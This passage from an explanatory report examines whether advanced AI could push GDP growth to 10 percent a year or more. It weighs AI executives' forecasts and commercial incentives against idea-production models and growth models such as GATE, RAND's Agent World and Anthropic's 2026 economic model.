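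But they conclude that AI that can broadly replace human labor "could plausibly" make growth about ten times faster. In the United States, that would mean around 20 percent a year, well below Musk's triple digits. Their conclusion also depends on AI having this ability, whereas Musk gave a date for double-digit growth without stating any condition.

### Commercial interest

Amodei and Musk both had reasons to want investors to expect a lot from AI. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public in November 2026, and SpaceX, which Musk runs, raised $75 billion in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). At the offering price, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). That price makes sense only if sales and profits grow a great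 deal. In Anthropic's video for investors, Amodei said AI could bring "an age of miracles", but he also said the company had to manage the risks carefully.

The companies' estimates of their potential markets were even larger. According to Fortune, Anthropic put its total addressable market, meaning its sales if every possible customer bought from it, at $30 trillion. SpaceX's estimate was $28.5 trillion. Fred Hickey, one of the critics Fortune quotes, called Anthropic's figure absurd because American GDP is only slightly larger. That comparison is a little unfair if the market is worldwide, since Patel puts worldwide wages at around $50 trillion a year. Still, $30 trillion is 60 percent of those wages, so the estimate already depends on AI being able to do much of the work people are paid for.

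A financial interest is a good reason to check a claim, but it doesn't make the claim false. Amodei first wrote about 20 percent growth in 2024, two years before the share sale, and he often mentions unemployment and inequality alongside growth. A cynic could reply that warnings about a technology's power also advertise it. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of other people its conduct affects. This may reduce the pressure to exaggerate, but it isn't evidence for any particular growth rate. Musk's missed deadlines are a better reason to doubt his forecast than his financial interest is. ForkLog points out that he had repeatedly promised fully self-driving Teslas, which had still not arrived when he made the forecast.

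Anthropic's spending is better evidence of what its leaders expect. The company has committed $895.4 billion to computing and infrastructure, of which $70 billion is due within 12 months, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). If revenue stayed at the third quarter's $17 billion, Anthropic would bring in $68 billion over a year. It also has other costs, so it must expect sales to keep growing, but it could meet the next year's commitments without anything close to tenfold growth. Its contracts are a large bet on demand for AI, and they could be profitable even if the American economy grew by only 3 percent a year.

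## Would a century of science in a decade produce such growth?

AI company leaders make bolder claims about science than about GDP. Amodei predicts that AI will fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years, which he calls the "compressed 21st century". This prediction does not by itself imply double-digit GDP growth, because it covers only part of science and because a discovery can take years or decades to change what an economy produces. GDP would grow by more than 10 percent a year if every field moved ten times faster and firms used each discovery immediately.

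### What the leaders predict

Amodei's estimate for the period after powerful AI arrives ranges from 50 years of progress in 10, a fivefold speed-up, to 100 years in 5, a twentyfold one. He presents it as a guess and extends it to neuroscience. In a passage that AI for Less Suffering quotes, he suggests that life expectancy could double to 150, because it nearly doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to about 75.

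Sam Altman's best-known version is more conditional. In *The Gentle Singularity*, published in June 2025, Altman (2025) considered what would happen if people could do "a decade's worth of research" in a year or even a month. He was writing about research on AI itself. Fortune (2025) explains that he meant people using AI to build better AI, a process not yet fully automated. Windows Central's *Sam Altman predicts superintelligence will trigger a 10x surge* (2024) attributes a broader prediction to him, that scientific breakthroughs will come ten times as fast and each year will be as revolutionary as a decade.

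Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told Fortune (2026) that a "new golden era of discovery" was close. He has also described AGI as "10 times the industrial revolution at 10 times the speed", according to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*. He used nearly the same words in a talk that Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) summarizes.

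Hassabis attached no growth rate to this comparison, but one can be estimated. British income per person grew by about 1 percent a year once industrialization was well under way, which multiplies income by 2.8 over a century. Fitting that gain into a decade requires growth of almost 11 percent a year. If "10 times" means that the gain is also ten times as large, the required rate is about 34 percent. He probably meant to convey scale, not to forecast GDP.

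### Why tenfold?

Amodei thinks more than half of all progress in biology comes from major discoveries made about once a year. Most of these are new tools for measuring or changing living things, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. He believes they could come at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers, which powerful AI would provide.

His evidence is that a small number of scientists make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck. Many of the discoveries also came later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes in general. Successful projects often had little money or support, so he doubts that funding was the main constraint. He adds that most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI systems could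 work on many at once.

These observations are good evidence that ingenuity is scarce in biology, but the number ten is a guess. Suppose the major discoveries account for half of progress and come ten times as often, while everything else continues at today's pace. Biology then moves 5.5 times as fast, and ten years bring 55 years of progress, near the bottom of Amodei's range. A higher figure requires the rest of biology to speed up too, which Amodei expects because he thinks the rest mostly follows from the major discoveries.

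He also describes several limits that intelligence cannot quickly change. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, good data are scarce, and living systems are hard to untangle. Clinical trials involve a lot of bureaucracy, and physical laws cannot be broken. He is therefore "very skeptical" that 100 years of progress could fit into one year, yet he is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years. These positions are compatible if experiments delay the first results by a roughly fixed time and many results then arrive together.

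McCarty, in *Levers for Biological Progress*, replies that Amodei says little about the tools laboratories would need. Cloning a piece of DNA and putting it into cells takes up to a week, and human cells divide only about once a day. The price of making DNA fell 200-fold in 25 years but has not fallen since 2020. McCarty also repeats a story from the biologist Sam Rodriques, whose laboratory spent six months discovering that a chemical from a rubber gasket was spoiling an experiment. McCarty agrees that AI will speed up biology, but thinks scientists must first make experiments faster and measurements better.

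If scientists spend five years of a project thinking and five years waiting for experiments, the project would still take five years even if AI did all the thinking instantly. A tenfold speed-up would also require cutting the waiting to one year, for instance by choosing experiments so well that far fewer are needed.

Amodei argues that clinical trials are slow mostly because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect any benefit. He thinks a very effective drug could get through in about a year. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) points out that even then, an American regulator held a key meeting almost a month after the trial results, possibly because it must give 15 days' public notice. A year is plausible for a vaccine, but a ten-year trial could not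 confirm that a treatment lets people live to 150.

### AI's record in research so far

AI models have improved quickly at answering scientific questions. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it did little better than random guessing on GPQA, a test of PhD-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that about 18 months later, the best models outscored people who had or were pursuing a PhD in those fields. The best models also matched experts on machine-learning problems with time limits of up to about four hours.

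MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in 2025, when the length of machine-learning tasks that models could complete was doubling about every seven months, so models can now do more than these scores show.

The scores are good evidence that AI can do difficult scientific reasoning, but a test question is already well defined, and nobody has to grow cells or build an instrument to answer it. Researchers often wait days for an experiment to finish, and they must also choose what to work on. Jones points out that computers in general can calculate very quickly, while people decide which hypothesis to test. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up research unevenly, most in mathematics, computer science and computational biology, and less where experiments are expensive or slow, as in drug development.

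AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, is an example of AI speeding up research. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that experimental methods would have needed 80 years to produce what AlphaFold did in one. They caution that AlphaFold doesn't explain why a protein folds as it does, or determine all the properties that matter for drugs. Scientists still have to test a drug in cells, animals and people, so making one step 80 times faster speeds up drug development by much less.

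The number of new medicines approved in 2026 is not a useful test of Amodei's prediction. Human trials often take years, so a drug that a 2026 model helped design could hardly have completed them by December.

### Ideas get harder to find

Even an enormous increase in research may speed up growth only for a while. Economists often describe how research produces ideas with this equation:

growth rate of ideas = α × S^λ × A^−β

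A is the stock of ideas, which economists measure by TFP. S is research input, roughly the number of researchers, and α is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated work. Ten times as many researchers produce ten times as much growth if λ is 1, but only 5.6 times as much if it is 0.75, because some of them pursue the same ideas. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder ideas become to find as they accumulate. If β is 3.1, each researcher adds only about 12 percent as much to growth once TFP has doubled.

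*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) tested this on American data. Research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, yet TFP grew more slowly than before. The paper concludes that the country must double its research effort about every 13 years just to keep growing at the same rate. It puts β at 3.4 for the whole economy, with λ at 1, and MacAskill and Moorhouse cite a later estimate of 3.1. β ranges across fields from 0.2 for computer chips to 7.2 on one measure of corn yields.

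Medicine shows the same pattern. In 1985, more than eight years of life were saved per 100,000 people for each published clinical trial on cancer. By 2006, the figure was just over one. Counting publications is a crude way to measure research, and the years saved per trial had risen between 1975 and the mid-1980s. Still, the later decline is a reason to doubt that ten times as much medical research would save ten times as many years of life.

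Suppose TFP grows by 1 percent a year, λ is 1 and β is 3.1, and AI suddenly raises research input tenfold in every field. TFP growth immediately rises to 10 percent. If research input then stays flat, growth falls as ideas get harder to find. In the table, a year of normal progress means TFP growth of 1 percent.

| Years after the jump | TFP growth per year | TFP (start = 100) | Years of normal progress |
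|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 100 | 0 |
| 1 | 7.6% | 109 | 9 |
| 2 | 6.2% | 117 | 16 |
| 5 | 3.9% | 135 | 30 |
| 10 | 2.4% | 158 | 46 |

After ten years TFP is about 58 percent higher, equal to some 46 years of normal progress, not 100. With the alternative values that Bloom and colleagues use when they allow for duplication (λ of 0.75 and β of 2.4), the gain equals only about 36 years. If capital keeps pace with output, 10 percent GDP growth requires TFP growth of 5.7 percent, and TFP growth in the table stays above that rate for only about two and a half years. These figures assume a tenfold jump in research in all fields, and a tenfold jump in biology alone would do much less.

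Research input must keep growing after the jump to produce the full century of science. With λ at 1 and β at 3.1, it would have to grow by about 36 percent a year and end the decade at 220 times its original level. MacAskill and Moorhouse use the alternative values and estimate that a century of science in a decade requires at least 600 times as much research, which means doubling it about once a year.

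They think AI could supply far more than that. In the scenario they call conservative, research effort grows fivefold a year once AI matches all human researchers combined, and the decade brings about 300 years of progress. A growing economy could also pay for more AI researchers, who could speed growth further, and some growth models include this feedback.

The weak point in MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimate is the assumption that thinking can make up for a shortage of laboratories. They test it by giving equipment and other physical inputs a 30 percent weight in research. If those inputs did not grow, the initial jump in thinking would need to be nearly four times larger, which AI could still manage on their projections. But their formula has an elasticity of substitution of one, which means that enough thinking can always replace missing equipment.

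Phil Trammell suggested a more pessimistic version to MacAskill and Moorhouse, in which AI researchers run out of work they can do in parallel and have to wait for experiments. Ten million times as much research then raises TFP growth from 1.5 percent to 19.6 percent, assuming ideas don't get harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that a tenfold speed-up is no longer clear in this case, but they still consider a century of progress in a decade more likely than not.

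More automation could even slow discovery. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) models research firms that combine existing ideas, where combinations of very different ideas are more valuable but harder to achieve. AI makes combining ideas easier, but it also leads firms to choose ideas that are closer together. Beyond a certain level of automation, the loss from choosing closer ideas outweighs the gains, and knowledge grows more slowly. This result comes from a numerical example with assumed values, so it shows that a slowdown is possible, not that it is likely.

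### From discoveries to GDP

A century of scientific discoveries in a decade would produce double-digit GDP growth only if firms and hospitals also put those discoveries to use faster, and if their use raised measured output.

If a century of progress in every field were put to use within the same decade, TFP would grow by about 10 percent a year. GDP would then grow by about 11 percent a year even if capital grew no faster than the 2.5 percent a year assumed earlier. If capital kept pace with output, GDP would grow by about 17 percent a year, but net investment would have to be around half of GDP.

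Slow adoption would make peak growth much lower. If scientists made a century's worth of discoveries in ten years, but each spread through the economy at a steady rate over 20 years, TFP growth would rise gradually to about 5 percent a year and stay there from the tenth year to the twentieth. GDP growth would peak at about 9 percent, just short of double digits. Anthropic's own economic model, which runs to 2030, includes only a small effect from faster research.

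Adoption delays may also explain why faster research is hard to find in growth figures. Altman wrote in 2025 that scientists were saying they were two or three times as productive as before AI. If that were true of all researchers and firms used the results immediately, TFP would have grown by 2 to 3 percent that year, assuming λ is 1 and TFP growth started at 1 percent. American GDP as a whole grew by only 2.1 percent. The scientists Altman heard from may also be unusual, or too optimistic about their own work.

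TFP growth depends just as much on which fields speed up. If biology and medicine produce a tenth of today's TFP growth, making them ten times faster raises TFP growth from 1 percent to 1.9 percent. For the same speedup to raise it to 5.7 percent, they would already have to produce more than half of today's TFP growth. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that slow fields don't have to hold back average progress, because mathematics and computer science could speed up enough to compensate. But they acknowledge that this average doesn't translate directly into TFP. When a sector becomes much more productive and people don't want much more of what it makes, its share of the economy shrinks. American farming became much more productive over the last century and now makes up less than 1 percent of GDP.

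Better health could also raise GDP by allowing people to work more and retire later. If total hours worked rose by an extra 20 percent over ten years, GDP would grow about 1.1 percentage points faster each year. That would be a large effect by ordinary standards, but only a small part of the increase needed to raise annual growth from 2 to 10 percent.

The benefit to people could be far larger than the gain in GDP. Suppose a million people each pay $1,000 for a treatment that gives them one more healthy year, which each of them values at $100,000. The extra years are worth $100 billion to them, while GDP includes at most the $1 billion they spend. If they would otherwise have spent the money on something else, GDP may not rise at all. If they are retired, GDP per person may fall slightly, because more people are alive to share the same output.

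## What must a growth model assume to reach ten percent or more?

Economists' models produce growth of 10 percent a year or more through two mechanisms. In one, machines replace workers, so a country can expand its workforce by building more machines. In the other, higher output pays for more research, and the discoveries raise output further. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review models of both and conclude that automating production would raise growth dramatically, while automating research alone might not. Even if machines could do every job, the economy might still grow by only 2 percent a year if they were expensive to build.

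### When machines can do every job

Normally each extra machine adds less than the one before, because there are only so many people to operate them. If machines can also do the operating, a new factory can come with its own workforce, and doubling the capital stock doubles output. Output is then a constant, B, times capital, and growth follows directly:

growth = (saving rate × B) − depreciation rate

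The saving rate is the share of output that goes into new capital, and the depreciation rate is the share of existing capital that wears out each year. Suppose capital is worth 3.5 times annual output, somewhat more than in the United States today, so B is 1/3.5, or 0.29. If people save 25 percent of output, new capital adds 25/3.5, or 7.1 percent, to the existing stock each year. If 5 percent of capital wears out, growth is 7.1 minus 5, or about 2 percent a year.

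The economy could keep growing at that rate without a single new invention, which today's economy can't do, but it would grow no faster than the American economy does now. For 10 percent growth, B has to slightly more than double, to 0.6. Growth would also reach 10 percent if people saved 52.5 percent of output, or if they saved 35 percent and B rose by half. If capital wears out or becomes obsolete faster, as computers do, B has to rise further. With depreciation of 10 percent, it has to nearly triple.

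B depends largely on the price of a machine worker, meaning all the equipment needed to replace one average person. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which firms can use capital either as ordinary equipment or as machine workers. If labor earns 60 percent of income today and firms divide their capital in the best proportion, B in the long run is:

B = 0.51 × (today's output ÷ today's capital) × (today's capital per worker ÷ price of a machine worker)^0.6

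American GDP is $32.5 trillion, the capital stock is 3.5 times GDP, and there are 165 million workers, so capital per worker is about $690,000. The table uses this figure and a depreciation rate of 5 percent.

| Price of a machine worker | B | Growth if people save 25% | Growth if people save 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $225,000 | 0.29 | 2% | 9% |
| $65,000 | 0.60 | 10% | 25% |
| $15,000 | 1.45 | 31% | 67% |
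| $2,500 | 4.2 | 101% | 207% |

The price of machine workers could fall quickly. At 15 percent a year, it would drop from $225,000 to $65,000 in less than eight years. Ordinary technical progress would take far longer. The economy would need nearly 70 years to reach 10 percent growth if B rose by 1 percent a year, about the usual pace of TFP growth.

### The price of a machine worker

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, estimate that an AI worker would cost about $15,000. They start from a rough estimate that the human brain performs 10^15 calculations per second, or about 3 × 10^22 a year. At the hardware prices they use, each dollar buys enough computing power for 2 × 10^18 calculations a year, so matching the brain costs about $15,000. They find that at that price, growth reaches 30 percent a year if people save 20 percent of output. Western countries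 have saved that much in the past, and several East Asian countries have saved considerably more. A delay of a few years between investing and using the new capital lowers the rate only a little.

The estimate assumes that AI software will be as efficient as the brain. It also covers only compute and electricity, though many jobs require physical work. If each machine worker also needed a $50,000 robot body, the total price would be $65,000 and growth would fall from 31 percent to 10 percent in the table above. Growth of 30 percent therefore depends on cheap robots as well as cheap chips, while growth of 10 percent is possible even if robots are quite expensive.

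Even a one-time gain from automation could bring the surge in output that Erdil and Besiroglu describe, but only if firms adopt the technology fast. Suppose the economy would grow 2 percent a year without AI, and automation makes it 2.1 times as large as it would otherwise have been. Growth would average 10 percent a year if that gain took ten years, but only 4.6 percent if it took thirty.

### Saving more than half of output

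*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) assumes in its baseline scenario that AI learns to do every human task within 20 years. Growth then settles at 18 percent a year, mainly because people save so much. In a more aggressive scenario, full automation takes five years. In both, wages collapse before machines can do everything, because labor is no longer scarce.

People in this model choose how much to save. B is 0.5, so a dollar of capital produces 50 cents a year, or 40 cents after depreciation of 10 percent. The model also assumes that people discount the future by 4 percent a year and that the parameter for how much they dislike uneven consumption is 2. Growth is then (0.5 − 0.1 − 0.04) ÷ 2, or 18 percent, with a saving rate of 56 percent.

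At the start of the scenario, before full automation, output is already 0.46 times capital, so B barely rises. To grow at an ordinary 2 percent, that starting economy needs a saving rate of about 26 percent. If people kept saving at that rate after full automation, growth would be only about 3 percent. The result is less sensitive to how much people dislike uneven consumption. Raising that parameter from 2 to 3 gives growth of 12 percent, and raising it to 4 gives 9 percent.

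Whether people would save that much is hard to predict. Trammell and Korinek point out that today, people who live mainly on wages save less than those who live mainly on capital income, so a shift of income toward capital could raise saving. But if retirees own most of the capital, they may prefer to spend the proceeds. Governments might also tax the new income to support people who had lost their wages, and much of that money would go to consumption.

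### When machines can do only some jobs

Growth could pass 10 percent well before machines can do everything, according to simulations with Epoch AI's GATE model. The model, described in *GATE* (2025), combines compute growth, task automation and investment decisions. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report that world growth exceeds 20 percent a year once AI can do 30 percent of economically useful tasks, and that reaching 30 percent growth requires automating 50 to 70 percent of tasks. These results assume an elasticity of substitution between tasks of about 0.6, so they already account for slow tasks holding back fast ones.

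In the same simulations, growth reaches 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call "extremely unlikely". To make the model less aggressive, they added three assumptions: AI developers capture only part of the value they create, investors don't know how much work AI will be able to do, and workers who lose their tasks cannot move to others. With these assumptions, growth reaches 12 percent when AI can do 40 percent of tasks.

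The weakest part of the model is probably investment. In the original simulations, the world should have spent $25 trillion on AI in 2025, about 24 percent of its output. That is 50 times the $500 billion planned for Stargate, OpenAI's data center project. Accounting for uncertainty and the difficulty of capturing value lowers the figure only to about 15 percent of output. Potlogea and Ho cannot fully explain the gap, but they take it as some evidence that the world is investing too little.

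If the model gets investment this wrong, its growth rates are doubtful too, because that spending builds the AI workforce so quickly. Potlogea and Ho acknowledge that GATE also leaves out the time firms need to adopt AI and the robots needed for manual work. It omits TFP growth too, but including that would raise its results.

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), from the research organization RAND, simulates growth with less compute. It compares a "Tool World", where AI only assists people, with an "Agent World", where AI can replace them entirely. Each AI agent does the work of one to ten people, and the price of compute falls by 15 percent a year. Agent World grows by only about 4 to 6 percent a year on average between 2025 and 2045, 3.8 percentage points faster than Tool World.

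This is because agents need compute, and society spends between 0.3 and 10 percent of GDP on it. Sytsma finds that this spending and the number of agents each unit of compute can support explain most of the difference between the simulations. By 2045, economies where AI agents make up at least 90 percent of researchers grow more than 15 percentage points faster than Tool World according to the paper's main text, or at least 25 points faster according to its summary.

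Sytsma assumes that AI is safe and that nobody obstructs its use, so the 4 to 6 percent is an average over favorable cases. Sytsma also lets AI replace workers completely, as Erdil and Besiroglu do, so the two accounts differ mostly in how many AI workers the economy builds. In most of Sytsma's simulations, it doesn't build enough in 20 years to reach 10 percent growth.

### Running into diminishing returns

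All these results weaken if doubling the capital stock doesn't quite double output. *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), from the think tank FAI, criticizes Davidson, as well as Erdil and Besiroglu, for relying on a "knife-edge" assumption. If a 1 percent rise in capital raises output by even slightly less than 1 percent, diminishing returns eventually make growth fade unless technology improves.

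FAI's objection is much more damaging to a forecast of growth just above 10 percent than to a forecast of much faster growth. Natural resources such as land and minerals earn less than 5 percent of income, according to Trammell and Korinek. Suppose their supply is fixed, so that returns to capital diminish slowly and a 1 percent rise in capital increases output by 0.95 percent. If capital starts out growing by 31 percent a year, it still grows by about 21 percent after the stock has multiplied a thousandfold. If it starts at 10 percent, growth falls to about 8.4 percent by the time the stock is ten times larger.

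Technical progress can offset the drag from fixed resources. If those resources earn 5 percent of income, long-run growth in Trammell and Korinek's formula is 20 times TFP growth, so TFP growth of 1 percent would eventually bring growth of 20 percent. But an economy that starts with capital worth 3.5 times output and saves 25 percent would need about a century just to reach 10 percent growth.

FAI also argues that demand might not keep up. A pizzeria may become more productive as it grows, but people get tired of pizza and buy hamburgers instead, and better ways of making pizza don't necessarily help with hamburgers. This is a good reason not to extrapolate from one booming industry to a whole economy. It is a weaker objection when AI can do any job, because the same AI could make the hamburgers.

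### When output pays for research

The second mechanism can keep growth rising even if capital has diminishing returns. In the equation for producing ideas, λ measures how much extra research speeds up progress, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. In the long run, doubling research input multiplies total factor productivity (TFP) by 2^(λ/β). In American data, λ/β is about 0.32, so doubling research input raises TFP by roughly 25 percent.

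If machines do all the work, including research, doubling the capital stock and the research effort together makes output 2 × 1.25, or 2.5 times as large. The economy can then more than double both again, and growth keeps speeding up. Erdil and Besiroglu show that this happens whenever λ/β + b is greater than 1, where b is the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1 percent. With λ/β at 0.32, b only has to exceed 0.68. If b were about 0.4, capital's share of American income today, the sum would be 0.72 and the feedback would die out.

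They consider this an answer to the knife-edge objection, even with fairly pessimistic assumptions. FAI replies that a research return estimated from human scientists would probably shrink toward zero if millions of AI researchers joined them. Nobody has observed research on that scale, so the historical estimate cannot show whether the return would shrink.

When the sum exceeds 1, output in the model eventually becomes infinite. That can't literally happen, so the result is best read as a sign that growth would keep rising until something outside the model stopped it. Growth could still take decades to become fast. For example, the fully automated economy that starts out growing by 2 percent could also have research that expands in step with output. If TFP growth starts at 1 percent and research doesn't suddenly jump, total growth takes around 45 years to reach 10 percent.

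Automating research while people still do the other work has a weaker effect. With λ/β at one third, Trammell and Korinek calculate that it would raise long-run TFP growth from a third of population growth to half of it, a tiny change. The temporary boost to growth could be much larger. If AI software matched the brain's efficiency, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. That capacity has been doubling about every ten months.

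λ/β is also much higher in the fields closest to AI. It is about 5 for computer chips, if chip research owes nothing to other industries, and above 1 for software. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, connect these fields in one model, so that progress in one makes research in the others more productive. Growth becomes explosive if this technological feedback, together with the extra research that higher output pays for, is stronger than the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. In a simulation based on recent AI trends, AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors. Output then goes to infinity within six years.

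The main doubt is whether the feedback is that strong. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), the condition for self-sustaining acceleration still has to be measured with economic feedback included. Researchers usually infer the strength of feedback from past trends. As Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains, if algorithms have improved faster than research effort has grown, the usual model predicts an explosion once AI does the research.

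Past growth reveals only the ratio of λ to β, however, and the same ratio is compatible with both a rapid explosion and almost no immediate effect. A ratio of one third could mean that λ is 1 and β is 3, or that λ is 0.01 and β is 0.03. In the first case, ten times as many researchers make progress ten times as fast at first. In the second, initial progress is only about 2 percent faster, because nearly all the added researchers duplicate one another's work or wait for the same experiments.

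Davidson relied on both mechanisms in 2021. He found that a wide range of ordinary growth models predict growth above 30 percent a year if AI lets capital replace labor very effectively, and he judged such growth by 2100 "plausible but far from certain".

### Benjamin Jones and Davidson

The economist Benjamin Jones, who reviewed Davidson's report, thought growth of 30 percent very unlikely. (He is not the Charles Jones who compiled the American growth record.) Like Clancy, he objected first that Davidson's tenfold rise is misleading because early growth was close to zero. If early growth was 0.03 percent instead of 0.3, the rise to 3 percent was a hundredfold, and if it was zero, the ratio is infinite. Jones considered only the difference between the early and modern rates reliable. Growth has risen by about three percentage points, and a rise from 3 percent to 30 would be nine times as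 large.

Davidson agreed that the ratio depends heavily on the starting figure, but replied that an economist in 1600 could have used the same argument to dismiss 3 percent growth. He also suggested counting only growth rates that had lasted through several doublings of the world economy, which would rule out arbitrarily low starting figures. His reply is a fair argument for keeping an open mind, and he did not offer it as proof that 30 percent growth is possible. Jones's way of counting also weighs against 10 percent growth, which would take more than twice the rise he accepts as precedent.

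Jones then asked how a country could physically rebuild itself fast enough to grow 30 percent a year, a rate that raises income about 700-fold in 25 years. He compared the rebuilding to the change from horses to airplanes, which required airports, supply chains and new skills, and made stables and coach drivers redundant. Owners and workers who stood to lose would try to block the new technology, as they already do at ordinary growth rates.

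How much a country must rebuild depends heavily on its growth rate. If 5 percent of capital wears out each year and total capital grows by 2 percent, about half of all capital is less than ten years old after a decade. With 10 percent growth the share is 77 percent, and with 30 percent growth it is 96 percent, so the country would have to build almost all of its capital within the decade.

In reply, Davidson described ways to grow with little new infrastructure. AI could give everyone excellent medical advice, teaching, legal work and software, and could guide less skilled workers through practical jobs. If everyone in the world consumed as much as people who now spend $1 million a year, average income would rise a hundredfold, which would take about 18 years at 30 percent growth. Even if professions and governments resisted, one region that allowed full automation would pull ahead, and others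 would then copy it or fall behind.

Jones answered that raising everyone to the living standards of today's rich is mostly catch-up growth. Poor countries already fail to adopt much existing technology because of corruption, conflict and insecure property rights, and he saw no explanation of how AI would solve those problems. He also thought plentiful AI services would become so cheap that they would soon count for little in GDP. He estimated that even if AI did half of all tasks at infinite speed, income would rise by only 50 percent. Davidson estimated a fourfold rise because he assumed that people can replace one task with another more easily.

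By the end, Jones and Davidson disagreed less about how long rapid growth could last. Jones found 30 percent growth more plausible for a limited period such as a decade, and Davidson agreed that it becomes less plausible the longer it lasts. Spread over ten years, Davidson's fourfold rise would by itself mean growth of about 15 percent a year, and Jones's 50 percent rise would mean about 4 percent.

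### How the leaders' numbers compare

The table shows what each model must assume to reach its result. The first two rows describe an advanced economy, and the GATE rows describe the world economy.

| Model | Work AI can do | Other main assumption | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Besiroglu | All | $15,000 per AI worker, 20% saving | 30% |
| Korinek and Suh, baseline | All, after 20 years | 56% saving | 18%, sustained |
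| GATE, Potlogea and Ho | 30% of tasks | Very large AI investment | Over 20% |
| GATE with obstacles, Potlogea and Ho | 40% of tasks | Workers cannot switch tasks | 12% |
| Agent World, Sytsma | All | 0.3–10% of GDP spent on compute | 4–6% on average to 2045 |
| Davidson and colleagues | All software research, 5% elsewhere | Feedback outweighs harder ideas | Rises without limit within six years |

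Amodei's figure of 10 to 20 percent falls within the range of these results, and he shares the models' central assumption that a country could run millions of AI workers. AI companies also expect the research feedback. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues note in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that Anthropic and OpenAI have said they plan to use their models to develop the next ones.

But Amodei gives his growth figures without saying how much of its income the country would have to save or what a machine worker would cost. He also defines powerful AI by its intellectual abilities, whereas in most of the models with double-digit growth, machines do physical work too. GATE is a partial exception because it requires only some tasks to be automated, but it reaches double-digit growth with far more investment than anyone is making.

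Musk's claims require much more extreme assumptions. The triple-digit growth he considers possible by about 2030 requires machine workers that cost around $2,500 each, including their bodies, if people save 25 percent of output, or about $8,000 if they save half. Among these models, only the original version of GATE matches his date of June 2027 for double-digit growth, and Potlogea and Ho reject that date.

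Nadella's test for rich countries, growth of 5 percent a year, is close to the average in Sytsma's Agent World.

Clark is the only one of the leaders who took his figure from a growth model, which was Anthropic's own. Sytsma cites an earlier suggestion by Clark, that AGI could bring growth of about 5 percent a year, as a sign that the Agent World results are in line with other people's expectations. The agreement between the two is weak evidence for either number, because Clark's earlier figure was an informal estimate and Sytsma's depends on how much compute he assumes society will buy.

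## What does Anthropic's own economic model need for 15 percent growth?

In Anthropic's model, growth reaches 15 percent only if, by 2030, AI can help with or take over half of the work Americans do, people use it for most of that work, and the country builds far more capital than it normally would. Korinek and colleagues published the model in September 2026 as a working paper of the Anthropic Institute, the company's research institute. The paper is the closest thing to a published calculation from a company whose chief executive talks about double-digit growth.

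Amodei made his growth claims before the paper came out, so they don't rest on it. Korinek and colleagues write that their scenarios "are not predictions" and attach no probabilities to them. They also say their views are not necessarily Anthropic's. Reuters' *Anthropic's Clark says AI's impact accelerating quickly* (2026) nevertheless described the model as "forecasting" the extreme result.

### The inputs

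The model treats the economy as a collection of tasks, such as reviewing contracts. Each task consists of many separate instances, such as the review of one contract. Either a person or a machine performs each instance. Three inputs describe how far AI has come:

- m is the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects, with each task weighted by the wages it earns.
- d is diffusion, the share of those tasks' instances that people or firms actually do with AI.
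- a is the productivity gain on each such instance, as a natural logarithm. A value of 0.30 means 35 percent more output for the same cost, 0.45 means 57 percent more, and 0.80 means a bit more than twice as much.

Multiplying m by d gives the share of all work done with AI. If AI affects 30 percent of tasks and people use it in 40 percent of the instances of those tasks, that share is 12 percent.

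The other inputs determine who gains and how smoothly the economy adjusts. One is the fraction of AI's work that it does without a worker. Another is how many new tasks for people appear for each task AI takes over. A third measures how easily workers change occupation. In normal times it is 0.17, meaning an hour spent looking for work in the other group of occupations is 17 percent as effective as an hour spent looking in one's own. The last is the elasticity of capital supply, the percentage by which the capital stock grows when the rent it earns rises by 1 percent.

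In the model, AI directly affects only what the paper calls cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), which employ 62 percent of American workers. It affects builders, drivers and cleaners only indirectly.

| Input in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI affects (m) | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Diffusion (d) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Gain per instance, in logs (a) | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
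| Share of AI's work done without a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Ease of changing occupation | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Elasticity of capital supply | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The results are for the start of 2030. Growth is the rate over the preceding twelve months.

| Result in 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth per year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
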